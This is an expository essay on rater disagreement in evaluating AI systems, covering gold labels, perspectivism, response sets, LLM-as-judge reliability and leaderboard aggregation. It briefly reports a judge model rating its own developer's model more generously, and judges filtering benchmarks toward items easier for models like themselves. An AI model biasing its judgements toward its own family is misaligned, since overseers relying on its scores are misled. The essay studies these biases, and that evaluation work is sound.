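Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's reply to the message about the brother's birthday. The reply suggests sending a card before phoning, and 60 raters call it empathic while 40 don't. Benchmark designers normally store "empathic" as the gold label and discard the other 40 ratings. Discarding them does little harm if those raters were careless, but they may have understood the sender better than the majority did, or reasonably wanted something else from a supportive reply.

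### Four sources of disagreement

Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works in *Beyond Consensus* and trace disagreement between raters to four sources: the text, the design of the task, raters' carelessness, and differences in how raters see things.

| Source | In the example | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | A rater skims the message | The same rater gives a different answer the next time |
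| Ambiguous item | Raters can't tell whether the sender wants advice | The split shrinks once raters learn what the sender wants |
| Vague instructions | Nobody has said whether useful advice counts as empathy | The split recurs on many replies that give advice, and shrinks with a clearer definition |
| Different outlooks | Some raters value practical help, others value being heard | Raters repeat their answers, and the split survives full context and a clear definition |

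Designers can estimate carelessness by having people rate some items twice. Xu and Jurgens cite research on four language tasks in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. If random slips cause this, two people with identical views would also disagree on 25% of yes-or-no items. Suppose two raters actually disagree on 40%, and let $d$ be the share of items on which their settled views differ. On those items they match only when exactly one of them slips, which happens 25% of the time, so

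$$0.40 = 0.25(1-d) + 0.75d$$

and $d$ is 0.30. The raters really differ on about 30% of the items. This is only a rough estimate, because someone torn between two answers might choose differently each time while reading carefully.

Ambiguity and vagueness need different remedies. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to infer what a speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Telling raters more about the sender of the birthday message would reduce ambiguity, but "empathic" would still be poorly defined.

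*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ambiguity with what they call polyphony, where several perspectives on the same text are valid. One of their ambiguous examples is a threat to "take out" a target, named with a word that could be a slur for a woman or the literal term for a female dog. Once raters know it refers to a dog, they should agree. "I hate boomers" is polyphonic because everyone understands it but people disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech.

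In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) look for vague instructions by replacing one overall label with several yes-or-no questions about each text. They tested this on sentences from commercial documents. Experts wanted to sort these sentences by the kind of benefit offered, such as efficiency or safety. For each question, the researchers took only the sentences with enough "yes" votes and checked how the votes split. Including every sentence would have made a question that rarely applied look clear, because raters would nearly always have agreed on "no".

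The unstable votes were concentrated in a few questions, so the designers knew which instructions to examine. Of the sentences that fitted at least one category, nearly half fitted more than one. Raters who had to choose one category could therefore disagree even if they had noticed the same things. An empathy benchmark would have this problem if it made raters label each reply as either "comfort" or "practical help", since a good reply may offer both.

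A clearer rule can also hide a difference in outlook. If the designers say that unrequested advice is never empathic, many of the 60 raters who liked the card suggestion may change their ratings even though their opinion of it is the same. Rair and colleagues call this approach prescriptive, because it enforces one interpretation, and contrast it with a descriptive approach that measures how people's judgements vary. To find out what the rule has hidden, designers could ask raters both whether the reply fits the benchmark's definition and whether they personally find it empathic.

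Differences in outlook don't always match demographic differences. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture does, and that demographic attributes often explain little on less socially charged tasks. A designer who finds no difference between men and women therefore hasn't shown that the disagreement is noise. A more informative test would be whether raters who dislike advice in one set of replies also dislike it in another.

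### The case against a single gold label

A majority vote tends to cancel out random mistakes, but not differences in outlook between groups of raters. Suppose 30% of raters belong to a community that a comment insults, and 70% of them call the comment offensive, compared with 20% of the other raters. The overall share is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.35, so the gold label is "not offensive". If the community had supplied 70% of the raters, the share would have been 0.55 and the label would have been "offensive", even though neither group's views had changed. Recruiting more raters in the original proportions would make the 35% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct for the mix of raters.

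*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) makes this argument about political images, where a majority label favours whichever group has the most raters. Sirotkina used about 82,000 ratings by 5,575 American adults to train a model that predicts how different groups will evaluate the same picture. The social division that mattered most varied from image to image, so recording only each rater's political party, for example, would leave some of the disagreement unexplained.

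Perspectivism is the view that the right label can depend on who is judging, so researchers should account for differences in perspective. Under weak perspectivism, designers consult varied raters and may give some more weight than others, but still produce one label. Under strong perspectivism, they keep the full spread of answers and expect a model to represent it.

Khurana and colleagues set out seven requirements for a model that handles subjective material:

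1. Recognise that the material is subjective.
2. Identify whether it is ambiguous, polyphonic or both.
3. Identify the cause.
4. Predict people's judgements accurately.
5. Reflect how common each judgement is.
6. Represent minority views.
7. Express all this without spoiling the user's experience.

The second requirement matters for the birthday message. If raters disagree because they don't know what the sender wants, a good model should ask, but asking the sender won't settle a disagreement about whether advice can be empathic at all. Khurana and colleagues looked at the experiments in 64 papers and found that the distinction between ambiguous and polyphonic material was still understudied. They also accept that their requirements can conflict, because a reply that lists every perspective may overwhelm the reader.

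### Error and the need for a decision

A defender of gold labels can reply that some disagreement is error. The GSM8K answer key contained 11 wrong answers, and preserving them as minority views would make no sense. Xu and Jurgens also describe raters who give poor answers or choose answers strategically to earn more money. A majority vote protects a benchmark from a few such raters.

Statisticians have a more refined method, which Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979. It assumes that each item $i$ has one true label $z$, and calculates the probability of all the ratings of that item as

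$$P(y_i)=\sum_z p(z)\prod_j p(y_{ij}\mid z,a_j)$$

Here $p(z)$ is how common each label is, $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s answer, and $a_j$ describes how often that rater gives each answer for each true label. The method searches for the values that best explain the ratings. It treats a rater who often disagrees with the others as unreliable and gives that rater less influence.

This works well for factual questions, such as whether a text mentions a city. With empathy, it can score raters as incompetent when they merely hold a minority view. If seven raters consistently consider advice unempathic and three consistently consider it empathic, the method will tend to assign the three high error rates, however carefully they read. Sirotkina warns that the opposite policy, strong perspectivism, can treat noise on a factual task as a perspective, and notes that one set of ratings often contains both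 noise and real differences in perspective.

An evaluation also has to support decisions. The bereavement charity needs to choose a chatbot, and a content filter has to show a comment or hide it, but neither decision requires a gold label at the start. If the designers keep all 100 ratings of the reply about the card, the charity can accept ordinary replies that half of raters approve of and require 90% approval for replies to people at risk of suicide. Once the designers have reduced the 60–40 split to the single label "empathic", the charity can't apply the stricter rule.

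### Scoring a model against a spread of opinion

Suppose 60% of people consider an action acceptable. Model A calls it acceptable every time, while model B does so in 55% of runs. A scores 100% and B scores 55% against the majority label. If we instead compare each model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share, A is off by 40 percentage points and B by 5.

Researchers often measure the difference between two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

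$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

$P(y)$ is the share of people who give answer $y$, and $Q(y)$ is the share of the model's runs that give it. The divergence is 0 when the two match perfectly. It is about 0.005 for model B and infinite for model A, because A never gives an answer that 40% of people give.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* uses the simpler difference between shares. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts so that models would be less likely to recognise them, and kept only the 7.2% of posts that GPT-4o-mini never identified as coming from the forum. They then asked each model to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, an average of 32 times.

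The average difference between models and people was 0.25 for the best GPT models, 0.28 for Claude models and 0.22 for a panel that combined several models. On dilemmas where people were almost evenly divided, the difference rose to about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.30 for the panel. Even the best of these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, often settled on one verdict for these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

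Some of that rise is sampling noise. If opinion is evenly divided, two random samples of 32 people will differ by about 0.10 on average, so even a perfect model would score around 0.10. Where 95% of people agree, it would score about 0.04. The GPT models' 0.34 is far too large for noise alone to explain.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. The match with people improved by 64.3% when the prompt included values that people had often cited on the same topic. The models could therefore produce a wider range of judgements than they did by default.

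The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the models, because people judged the original posts and the models were given rewritten ones. A detail lost in rewriting could change a verdict. The researchers also left out comments that blamed everyone, blamed nobody or asked for more information. Those requests would have helped identify the ambiguous dilemmas.

Matching the human distribution isn't always the right aim, either. If a model calls Sam's lie acceptable in 60% of conversations, it may match public opinion, but Sam will get a single verdict that depends on chance. Khurana and colleagues describe two alternatives. The model can summarise the reasonable views in one reply, or adapt its answer to the user's values. A distribution is useful to a researcher predicting survey results, but Sam would probably learn more from a summary of the main views.

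### When one rater accepts two answers

A distribution of ratings can still mislead if each rater had to pick one answer, a format called forced choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how this affects the choice of a judge model, a language model that rates other models' output. Developers usually choose the judge model that agrees best with human ratings, which are typically collected by forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues propose collecting response sets instead, in which a rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

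An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out how an opinion turns into a forced choice:

1. Each rater has a response set that they would give after careful thought. The list $\theta^*$ gives the share of raters with each set.
2. Some raters make mistakes. The matrix $E$ gives the chance that a rater with one set reports another.
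3. Raters who accept several options must pick one. The matrix $F$ gives the chance of each choice.

Together, these steps produce the forced-choice distribution $O$:

$$O = F(E\theta^*)$$

Suppose 60% of raters think that both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable labels for a comment, while 40% accept only "not toxic". Nobody makes mistakes, so $E$ has no effect. Raters who accept both labels choose "toxic" one time in ten. With columns for "toxic only", "not toxic only" and "both", the calculation is

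$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.1\\0&1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.4\\0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.06\\0.94\end{pmatrix}$$

When raters are forced to choose one label, 6% choose "toxic", although 60% would accept that label. We can't infer the 60% from the 6%, because the result would be the same if 6% of raters accepted only "toxic" and 94% accepted only "not toxic". Adding more raters wouldn't help. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets (the sets of labels raters would accept) only if every possible set has its own option, such as a "maybe" that raters must choose when they accept both labels.

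Suppose one judge model, Judge A, never accepts both labels. Another, Judge B, accepts the same labels as the human raters, but when it accepts both, it chooses "toxic" nine times in ten.

| | Chooses "toxic" | Accepts "toxic" | Accepts "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6% | 60% | 100% |
| Judge A | 6% | 6% | 94% |
| Judge B | 54% | 60% | 100% |

On forced choice, A matches people perfectly and B looks far too strict. On response sets, B matches perfectly, while A's squared error is 0.54² + 0.06², or about 0.30. If a website wants to hide comments that at least half of people would accept calling toxic, B makes the right decision and A makes the wrong one, but a developer who relied on forced choice would pick A.

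Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, factuality and relevance. Judge models chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In an example from the project's code repository, the best judge model, o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice.

The 31% is the largest loss, and it depends on an assumption about which answers raters would have accepted. According to the earlier version, the existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate human response sets. They varied $\beta$, the chance that someone who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. In the toxic comment example, $\beta$ is 0.54/0.94, or about 0.57. With eight judge models, comparing whole forced-choice distributions by Kullback–Leibler divergence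 worked almost as well as using response sets until $\beta$ reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Using response sets therefore matters most when many raters would accept both options, but the experiments didn't measure how many would.

The framework also assumes that all undecided raters resolve their doubts about an item in the same way. People who are often the target of insults may lean towards "toxic" while others lean towards "not toxic", and a single matrix could not represent this difference. Response sets from each group would therefore be worth collecting. This needn't require many items, because in the simulations about 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to choose judge models almost as well as with complete response sets.

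Response sets still don't settle whether a website should hide a comment. Everyone in the example accepts "not toxic" as well, so a site that hides a comment only when most people reject that label would leave this one up. A site for children and a forum for political argument could reasonably choose different rules. Guerdan and colleagues leave the threshold to whoever designs the evaluation.

### Whose agreement should count?

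Researchers choose the raters before doing any of these calculations. In Guerdan and colleagues' framework, the rater population could be a system's users in one region, women over 45 or licensed radiologists. A different population may have different response sets, so a different judge model may rank highest.

Several groups have a reasonable claim to judge the replies. Users know whether a reply felt supportive, but Chi and colleagues' study suggested that clinically trained raters may be better at noticing when it feeds a grievance. People outside the conversation have a claim too. The advice affects the brother, although he never sees the reply to the birthday message. Families and cultures also differ on who should make the first move after a quarrel, and an average across cultures might suit none of them.

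Designers can't choose between the groups from the data alone. If they picked the group with the highest kappa, ten graduates of the same counselling course might beat a more varied panel just by thinking alike. If they picked the group whose ratings best predict an outcome, they would have to decide which outcome matters more, which brings back the original disagreement. Users' ratings might predict how the sender feels the next morning, while clinicians' ratings might predict whether the brothers are speaking a year later.

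Sampling raters in proportion to the population isn't neutral either. Giving everyone an equal say seems fair for a general question about politeness, but less fair when a comment insults a small community whose members would always be outvoted. Expertise doesn't settle whose judgement should count, because people can be experts in different things. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. The members may know better what a phrase means locally, while the academics may apply a definition more consistently.

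Xu and Jurgens also describe Jury Learning, a method that predicts how individual raters would vote and lets the user choose the make-up of a jury. The user can see how the verdict changes when, say, half the jurors come from the community that a comment targets, but someone still has to choose which jury to use and defend that choice.

Statistics can show when the choice between users' and clinicians' judgements matters. If both groups rank five chatbots in the same order, the bereavement charity doesn't need to choose between the groups. If they rank the chatbots in opposite orders, it does, and averaging the two rankings means choosing to give users and clinicians equal weight.

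## Language models as raters

Paying users and clinicians to read thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so many benchmark designers use a judge model instead. This can work well. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to matching an expert's ratings of empathy when it had detailed instructions and examples. But if the standard is agreement among people well placed to judge, such as clinicians and people seeking support, a judge model's rating is only a prediction of what those people would say.

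### How a judge model scores a conversation

Designers give the judge model a conversation, a rubric that defines the quality being rated, and a scale with a description of what earns a high or low score. Some add examples rated by experts. The judge returns a score, often with a supporting quotation, and designers may average the scores from several runs.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, by Yuming Huang and colleagues of the Cylingo team, used this method to compare the emotional support offered by 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months. In one scenario, a warehouse coordinator's partner miscarried three months ago. He writes that when everyone asks how she is doing, he tells them she's hanging in there, then goes to sit in his truck. GPT-5.5 plays him, with private notes that he wants his grief to count and doesn't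 want strategies.

After the tested model has replied three times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of nine dimensions. On one of these, advice restraint, a model scores low if it offers solutions to someone who is clearly venting, and in the middle if it acknowledges the person's feelings but immediately gives advice. It scores high if it withholds advice nobody asked for, or offers it gently after a substantial acknowledgement.

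Errors can come from the rubric. Another dimension measured whether a model contradicts itself, but its instructions didn't make clear which end of the scale was good. Claude gave 222 conversations a score of 8 or more, and GPT-5.4 gave 218 of them less than 3. The designers could find this fault because the two judges applied the scale in opposite directions. If both had made the same mistake, their scores would have matched.

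A judge may also favour models from its own developer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated itself 1.42 points above its predecessor on advice restraint, while GPT-5.4 put the improvement at 1.00 and GLM-5 at 0.38. Running Claude again wouldn't reveal such a bias, because its scores for a conversation typically varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, compared with about 1.4 between different judges. Huang and colleagues therefore had judges from five developers score a sample of 297 conversations and took the median, which helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

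### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far language-model judges share their mistakes. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had also labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when its label differed from the majority's.

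If the judges had made independent errors, a majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge managed 71.8%. Kohli converts the overlap in errors into an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. Nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding judges of the same kind could not raise the number of equivalent votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

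Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, as they did for 319 pairs, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, which would almost never happen with independent judges. Weighting the votes by each judge's estimated accuracy, as Dawid and Skene's method does, recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

The comparison is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli could identify the best judge only by using the human labels. The average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so a designer who didn't know which judge to trust would still have gained 4.5 points on average from the vote. Some "errors" may also be reasonable minority readings, but Kohli calculated that people's disagreement about each pair explained only 6.8% of the gap between 94% and 72%.

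### Three substitutes for a human standard

Huang and colleagues argue that human ratings can't anchor a benchmark of emotional support, because people's ratings of conversations correlate only about 0.45 with each other. They automated part of the construction instead. They wrote the nine dimensions by hand, and a program then dropped two that largely duplicated others. Next, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed new dimensions, and the program accepted a change only if it raised

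$$F=\text{discrimination}\times\text{reliability}\times\text{transfer}\times\text{orthogonality}$$

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Discrimination is how far apart related models score, and transfer is how far apart they remain on a topic held back from the search. Reliability is how closely scores repeat when the same judge runs again, and orthogonality is how little the dimensions overlap. Because the factors are multiplied, a change that brings one close to zero can't score well by improving another. The program accepted four new dimensions, including the pacing of a conversation and support for the user's own choices, and stopped after four rounds without an improvement.

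$F$ does not depend on whether a dimension is relevant to support. Reply length, for example, could score well on all four factors, since it differs between models, gives the same result when measured again, applies to any topic and may overlap little with the other dimensions. Claude proposed more sensible dimensions, but $F$ would not have filtered out a bad one. The result on advice restraint doesn't depend on this step, because people wrote that dimension.

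In place of human ratings, Huang and colleagues offer what they call three certificates:

- Reliability: the judges from five developers score consistently, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91.
- Cross-instrument replication: the findings recur with judges other than Claude. Each of the other four correlates between 0.47 and 0.63 with Claude, and the five together have an estimated reliability of about 0.84.
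- Historical-footprint calibration: five older OpenAI models, released up to 17 months before Claude's current version, rescored 30 conversations. More capable judges agreed more with Claude, with no sudden break between generations. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges are detecting something real, not a quirk of recent training.

All three are forms of agreement between language models, and the first two use the same five judges, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The results from the older judges are inconclusive too. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) cites evidence that models' judgements become more alike as the models improve, so a shared bias could also make agreement rise with capability.

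The figure of 0.84 shows the difficulty. It comes from the Spearman–Brown formula, which for five judges with an average correlation of $\bar r$ is

$$r_5=\frac{5\bar r}{1+4\bar r}$$

The Spearman–Brown formula has the same denominator as Kohli's, but it counts whatever the judges share as the quality being measured, so a higher correlation is better. In Kohli's formula a higher correlation is worse, because it is the correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli could separate errors from correct judgements because people had labelled every pair. Without human labels, nobody can tell how much of the judges' agreement comes from recognising good support and how much from shared mistakes.

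Another experiment gives the rubric better support. Huang and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to behave in five different ways and predicted how the versions should rank. On advice restraint, the version told to be an ideal supporter scored 9.7, and the one that always listed action steps scored 2.4. Of 16 predictions about the flawed versions, 13 were correct. The three wrong predictions all involved a version that only referred people to a helpline. It scored 2.0 for restraint despite giving no other advice, apparently because the judge treated the referral as a way of avoiding the user. The rubric can therefore distinguish between versions with exaggerated differences. However, real chatbots differ much less, and the judge was the same model that had produced all five versions.

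### The fall in advice restraint

Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for advice restraint fell by 2.44 points (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17). It was the only fall of more than a point among 26 changes from one model generation to the next, and GPT-5.4 later regained 1.71 points. The overall score fell by only 0.32 points, because it is the average of nine equally weighted dimensions and the changes in the other eight added up to −0.40.

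Huang and colleagues then told GPT-5 to reflect and validate, and not to advise unless asked. Its restraint score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, above GPT-4.1's usual 8.27. They conclude that GPT-5 had kept the ability to show restraint but didn't use it by default. They hypothesize that training models to be helpful may have taught them to solve problems when they should listen.

Evidence other than Claude's scores also supports the direction of the change. A simple search for phrases such as "have you tried" found unsolicited advice in 35% of GPT-5's turns and 18% of GPT-4.1's. The fall also appeared when three other models took turns playing the user.

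The size of the fall is much less certain, because the reported 2.44 points comes from one judge, Claude. In the experiment with the added instruction, GPT-5 gained 3.46 points when Claude was the judge, but only 1.67 with GPT-5.4 and 1.50 with GLM-5. All three judges gave the restrained replies high scores, but Claude gave GPT-5's ordinary replies 5.91 while the others gave them between 8.1 and 8.5. That difference is about as large as the reported fall. GPT-4.1 might also score higher with the other judges, in which case much of the fall would remain.

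The added instruction also comes close to giving GPT-5 the marking scheme. Huang and colleagues describe advice restraint as knowing when not to advise, but a model given the instruction doesn't have to work that out. The scenarios don't test whether a model withholds advice from someone who needs it, because a filter removed scenarios that steered the supporter towards particular advice. GPT-5 with the instruction might do well with the grieving coordinator and badly with someone who needs to decide by Saturday whether to phone a brother.

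### Do the people in the conversations agree?

Huang and colleagues also applied their rubric to real conversations between people seeking support and human supporters, who had rated the conversations themselves. The table compares Claude's scores with those ratings for 65 conversations. Kendall's tau compares how many pairs of conversations two measures put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders.

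| What the participants reported | Spearman correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter's rating of their own relevance | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Seeker's rating of the supporter's relevance | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Seeker's rating of the supporter's empathy | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Fall in the seeker's distress | 0.06 | not reported |

The paper's main figure for agreement with people, 0.40, compares Claude's ratings with the supporters' ratings of themselves. That is similar to how well human raters usually agree with each other. But the people who needed help are a more natural standard for empathy, and their ratings had little relation to Claude's.

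Even the 0.40 is doubtful. It comes from a shortcut formula for Spearman's correlation,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a conversation's ranks on the two measures. The formula assumes that there are no ties, but supporters mostly rated themselves 4 or 5 out of 5. Suppose a judge ranks five conversations from 1 to 5, and all five supporters give themselves a 5. Their ratings contain no information, and each shares the middle rank of 3. The squared differences are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so the formula gives 1 − 60/120, or 0.50. A figure of 0.40 from ratings with many ties is therefore weak evidence of any relation, and the tau of 0.15 is a safer guide.

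Judge models from three other developers had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 with Claude on conversations from the same collection. The models agreed closely with each other, but the people who received the support rated it quite differently. The certificates can't detect this difference, though recipients' ratings are a rough standard because grateful people tend to rate generously.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings hold among language-model judges and have not been checked against human ratings, because nobody has asked people to apply the same rubric. They also note that the main scores depend on one judge, whose developer's models are among those tested, and that they did not choose advice restraint as their target in advance.

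### High agreement and poor detection

Judging whether a sentence sounds natural ought to be easier for a language model than judging empathy, because the sentence is all the context a rater needs. It still depends on human judgement, since the standard is what native speakers accept. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether models could replace people in checking a benchmark made of sentence pairs. Each pair contains one sentence that the benchmark's designers consider acceptable and one they don't. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and for 19 pairs no more than half of the people chose the intended sentence.

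| Who checked the labels | Agreement with the majority of other people | Share of unsupported labels found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7% | 17% |

The models agreed with the majority more often than five people did, yet they missed at least four in five of the labels that speakers didn't support. Both results are possible because such labels are rare, making up only 19 of the 348. A checker that approved every label would be right about 329 of them (94.5%) but would find none of the 19. A person who found 9 of the 19 but wrongly objected to a tenth of the other labels would be right about only 305 (88%), yet would be far more useful to someone looking for unsupported labels.

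The exact percentages are uncertain because there are only 19 such pairs. The models also did better on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, where they found 38–46% of the unsupported labels, compared with 50% for one person. They found more unsupported labels when asked to rate each sentence separately, but they also rejected many labels that speakers supported.

The model-based checks tended to reject pairs that the tested models also got wrong. In one French pair, 92% of speakers preferred "matériaux" to "médiums" as the word for a painter's oils and watercolours. All of the checks rejected the speakers' choice, and only two of the ten smaller language models taking the test agreed with the speakers. Across the English and French pairs that speakers supported, the ten models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs Gemini rejected in its separate ratings than on the pairs it accepted.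 Deleting all the pairs Gemini rejected raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random.

People also tended to object to hard pairs, but the difference was smaller, at 13.7 points for one person. A judge model can therefore make a benchmark easier for models like itself by removing questions on which people and models differ. In an empathy benchmark, those might be the conversations where a warm reply misses what the person needs.

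### Ratings and the outcome they serve

Agreement with human raters is usually a proxy for something else. Schools, for example, have experts rate lessons because good teaching should help children learn. Hardy and Kim compared ratings of lessons with an estimate of how much each teacher's pupils had learned that year, relative to what their earlier results predicted. They had 16 models rate aspects of the teaching, such as how the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes, from transcripts of mathematics lessons for American nine- to eleven-year-olds. Trained observers had rated the same lessons from video.

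The models' ratings resembled each other more than they resembled the observers' ratings. Models that agreed better with the observers didn't do better at identifying the classes that learned more, and many did worse. In many cases, the lessons a model rated higher tended to come from classes that learned less. Using only the ratings on which three models agreed often made this worse, as did giving more weight to models that scored well on tests of teaching knowledge. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in error, so switching to another model is unlikely to solve the problem.

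The estimates of learning are noisy, so some of the remaining 85% may be noise that no judge could remove. A year's progress also depends on far more than one lesson, and the models read partial transcripts while the observers watched videos. The study shows that a judge's agreement with experts is poor evidence of its agreement with the outcome, so the latter has to be checked separately. It can't show that a particular rating was wrong.

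### Replacing, supplementing and screening

A judge model can reasonably replace human raters when the quality being rated is visible in the text and people in a position to judge it largely agree, as with whether a reply contains advice. Designers should first compare the judge's ratings with people's ratings on new conversations of the kind the benchmark uses. The sample should include enough bad replies to measure how many the judge detects. Designers should also check the results separately for each tested model, in case the judge favours one of them, and repeat the comparison for each new version of the judge.

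A model rater needs to do more than match human agreement when people agree poorly with each other. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) had GPT-4o judge whether models abandoned their positions under philosophical argument. GPT-4o agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other (kappa was 0.51 on 152 items for GPT-4o and 0.40 on 30 of them for the two people). Most disagreements concerned what counted as partly giving way, so clearer instructions would help more than a better judge.

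A language model judge can supplement human ratings when it has a known bias or when reasonable people disagree. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 of a chatbot's replies an average score of 7.8. People then rate a random 100 of those replies and give them an average of 6.9, while the judge's average for the same 100 is 7.7. The human average is 0.8 lower, so the corrected average for all 1,000 is 7.0. Each chatbot needs its own correction because a judge's bias can vary with the replies it rates. Claude, for example, was more than two points harsher than other judges on GPT-5's ordinary replies but not on its restrained ones. Kohli cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it rates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

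If the judge misses many failures, it should only be used to screen items. Tang and Qu recommend sending the items it flags to people instead of deleting them. People should also read a random sample of the items it passes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies dismiss the user's feelings and the judge catches ten. The other 40 are among the roughly 980 replies it passed, so checking 100 of those at random would turn up about four and show that the judge is missing failures.

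A claim about what a chatbot does for people needs evidence from those people. The bereavement charity could use a judge model to discard chatbots that lecture or dismiss callers, but it could only find out whether callers feel less alone the next day by asking them.

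## What happens when scores are combined into a leaderboard

Suppose callers to the bereavement charity rate two chatbots out of 10 for warmth and for how well the replies fit what they needed. Model A scores 8 for warmth and 4 for fit, while model B scores 6 and 5.5. The charity has to combine each model's two scores to name a winner.

| | Warmth | Fit | Equal weights | Warmth 40%, fit 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
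| Model A | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Model B | 6 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 5.7 |

A wins if warmth carries more than about 43% of the weight, and B wins if it carries less. Even equal weighting is a judgement that warmth matters exactly as much as fit, and the callers' ratings provide no evidence for or against that judgement.

### What a single rank assumes

A leaderboard ranks every model on a single scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, points out that people who use a score to rank one laboratory above another are making a claim about a hidden property, such as reasoning or safety. If the score combines two properties, a model may rank first only because of how they were weighted, without having the most of either.

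Averaging also assumes that the scales are comparable. If the charity had recorded fit out of 100, A would have 8 and 40, and B would have 6 and 55. The averages would be 24 and 30.5, so B would win even though the callers' judgements were the same. Putting both scores on the same scale prevents this, but one score may still vary more than the other. If nearly every chatbot scores between 7 and 8 for warmth but anywhere from 2 to 9 for fit, fit will decide most of the ranking even with equal weights.

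In an average, high scores can make up for low ones, so a chatbot that dismisses suicidal callers could still rank first if it scores well enough with everyone else. Averaging can also hide a change in a single score. For example, GPT-5's overall score reflected little of its fall in advice restraint.

The gaps between models also have to be larger than the error in their scores. If each average in the example has a standard error of 0.2, and the errors are independent, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, so A's lead of 0.25 under equal weights could easily be chance.

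### Item response theory

Each benchmark already combines many results into one score, usually the share of questions a model gets right. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, objects that a simple average treats all the questions as interchangeable. Some questions are harder, some reveal little about the ability being tested, and a few are faulty, so that stronger models do worse on them.

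Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse human tests, estimates these differences from the pattern of answers. In its two-parameter form, the probability that model $m$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$P_{mj}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability. The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the discrimination $a_j$ is how steeply that chance rises around that point. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0, and two models have abilities of −1 and 1. If the question's discrimination is 0.5, their chances of answering correctly are 38% and 62%. If it is 2, their chances are 12% and 88%, so their answers are much better evidence of which model is stronger. A third parameter can allow for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

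When every model answers the same questions, the weight of a correct answer in this formula depends on the question's discrimination, not its difficulty, although Federiakin writes that correct answers to harder questions should count for more. Difficulty matters when models answer different questions, because the method can then adjust for one model having had an easier set.

Some questions require more than one ability. The multidimensional form gives each question a separate discrimination for each ability:

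$$P_{mj}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_{j1}\theta_{m1}+a_{j2}\theta_{m2}+d_j)}}$$

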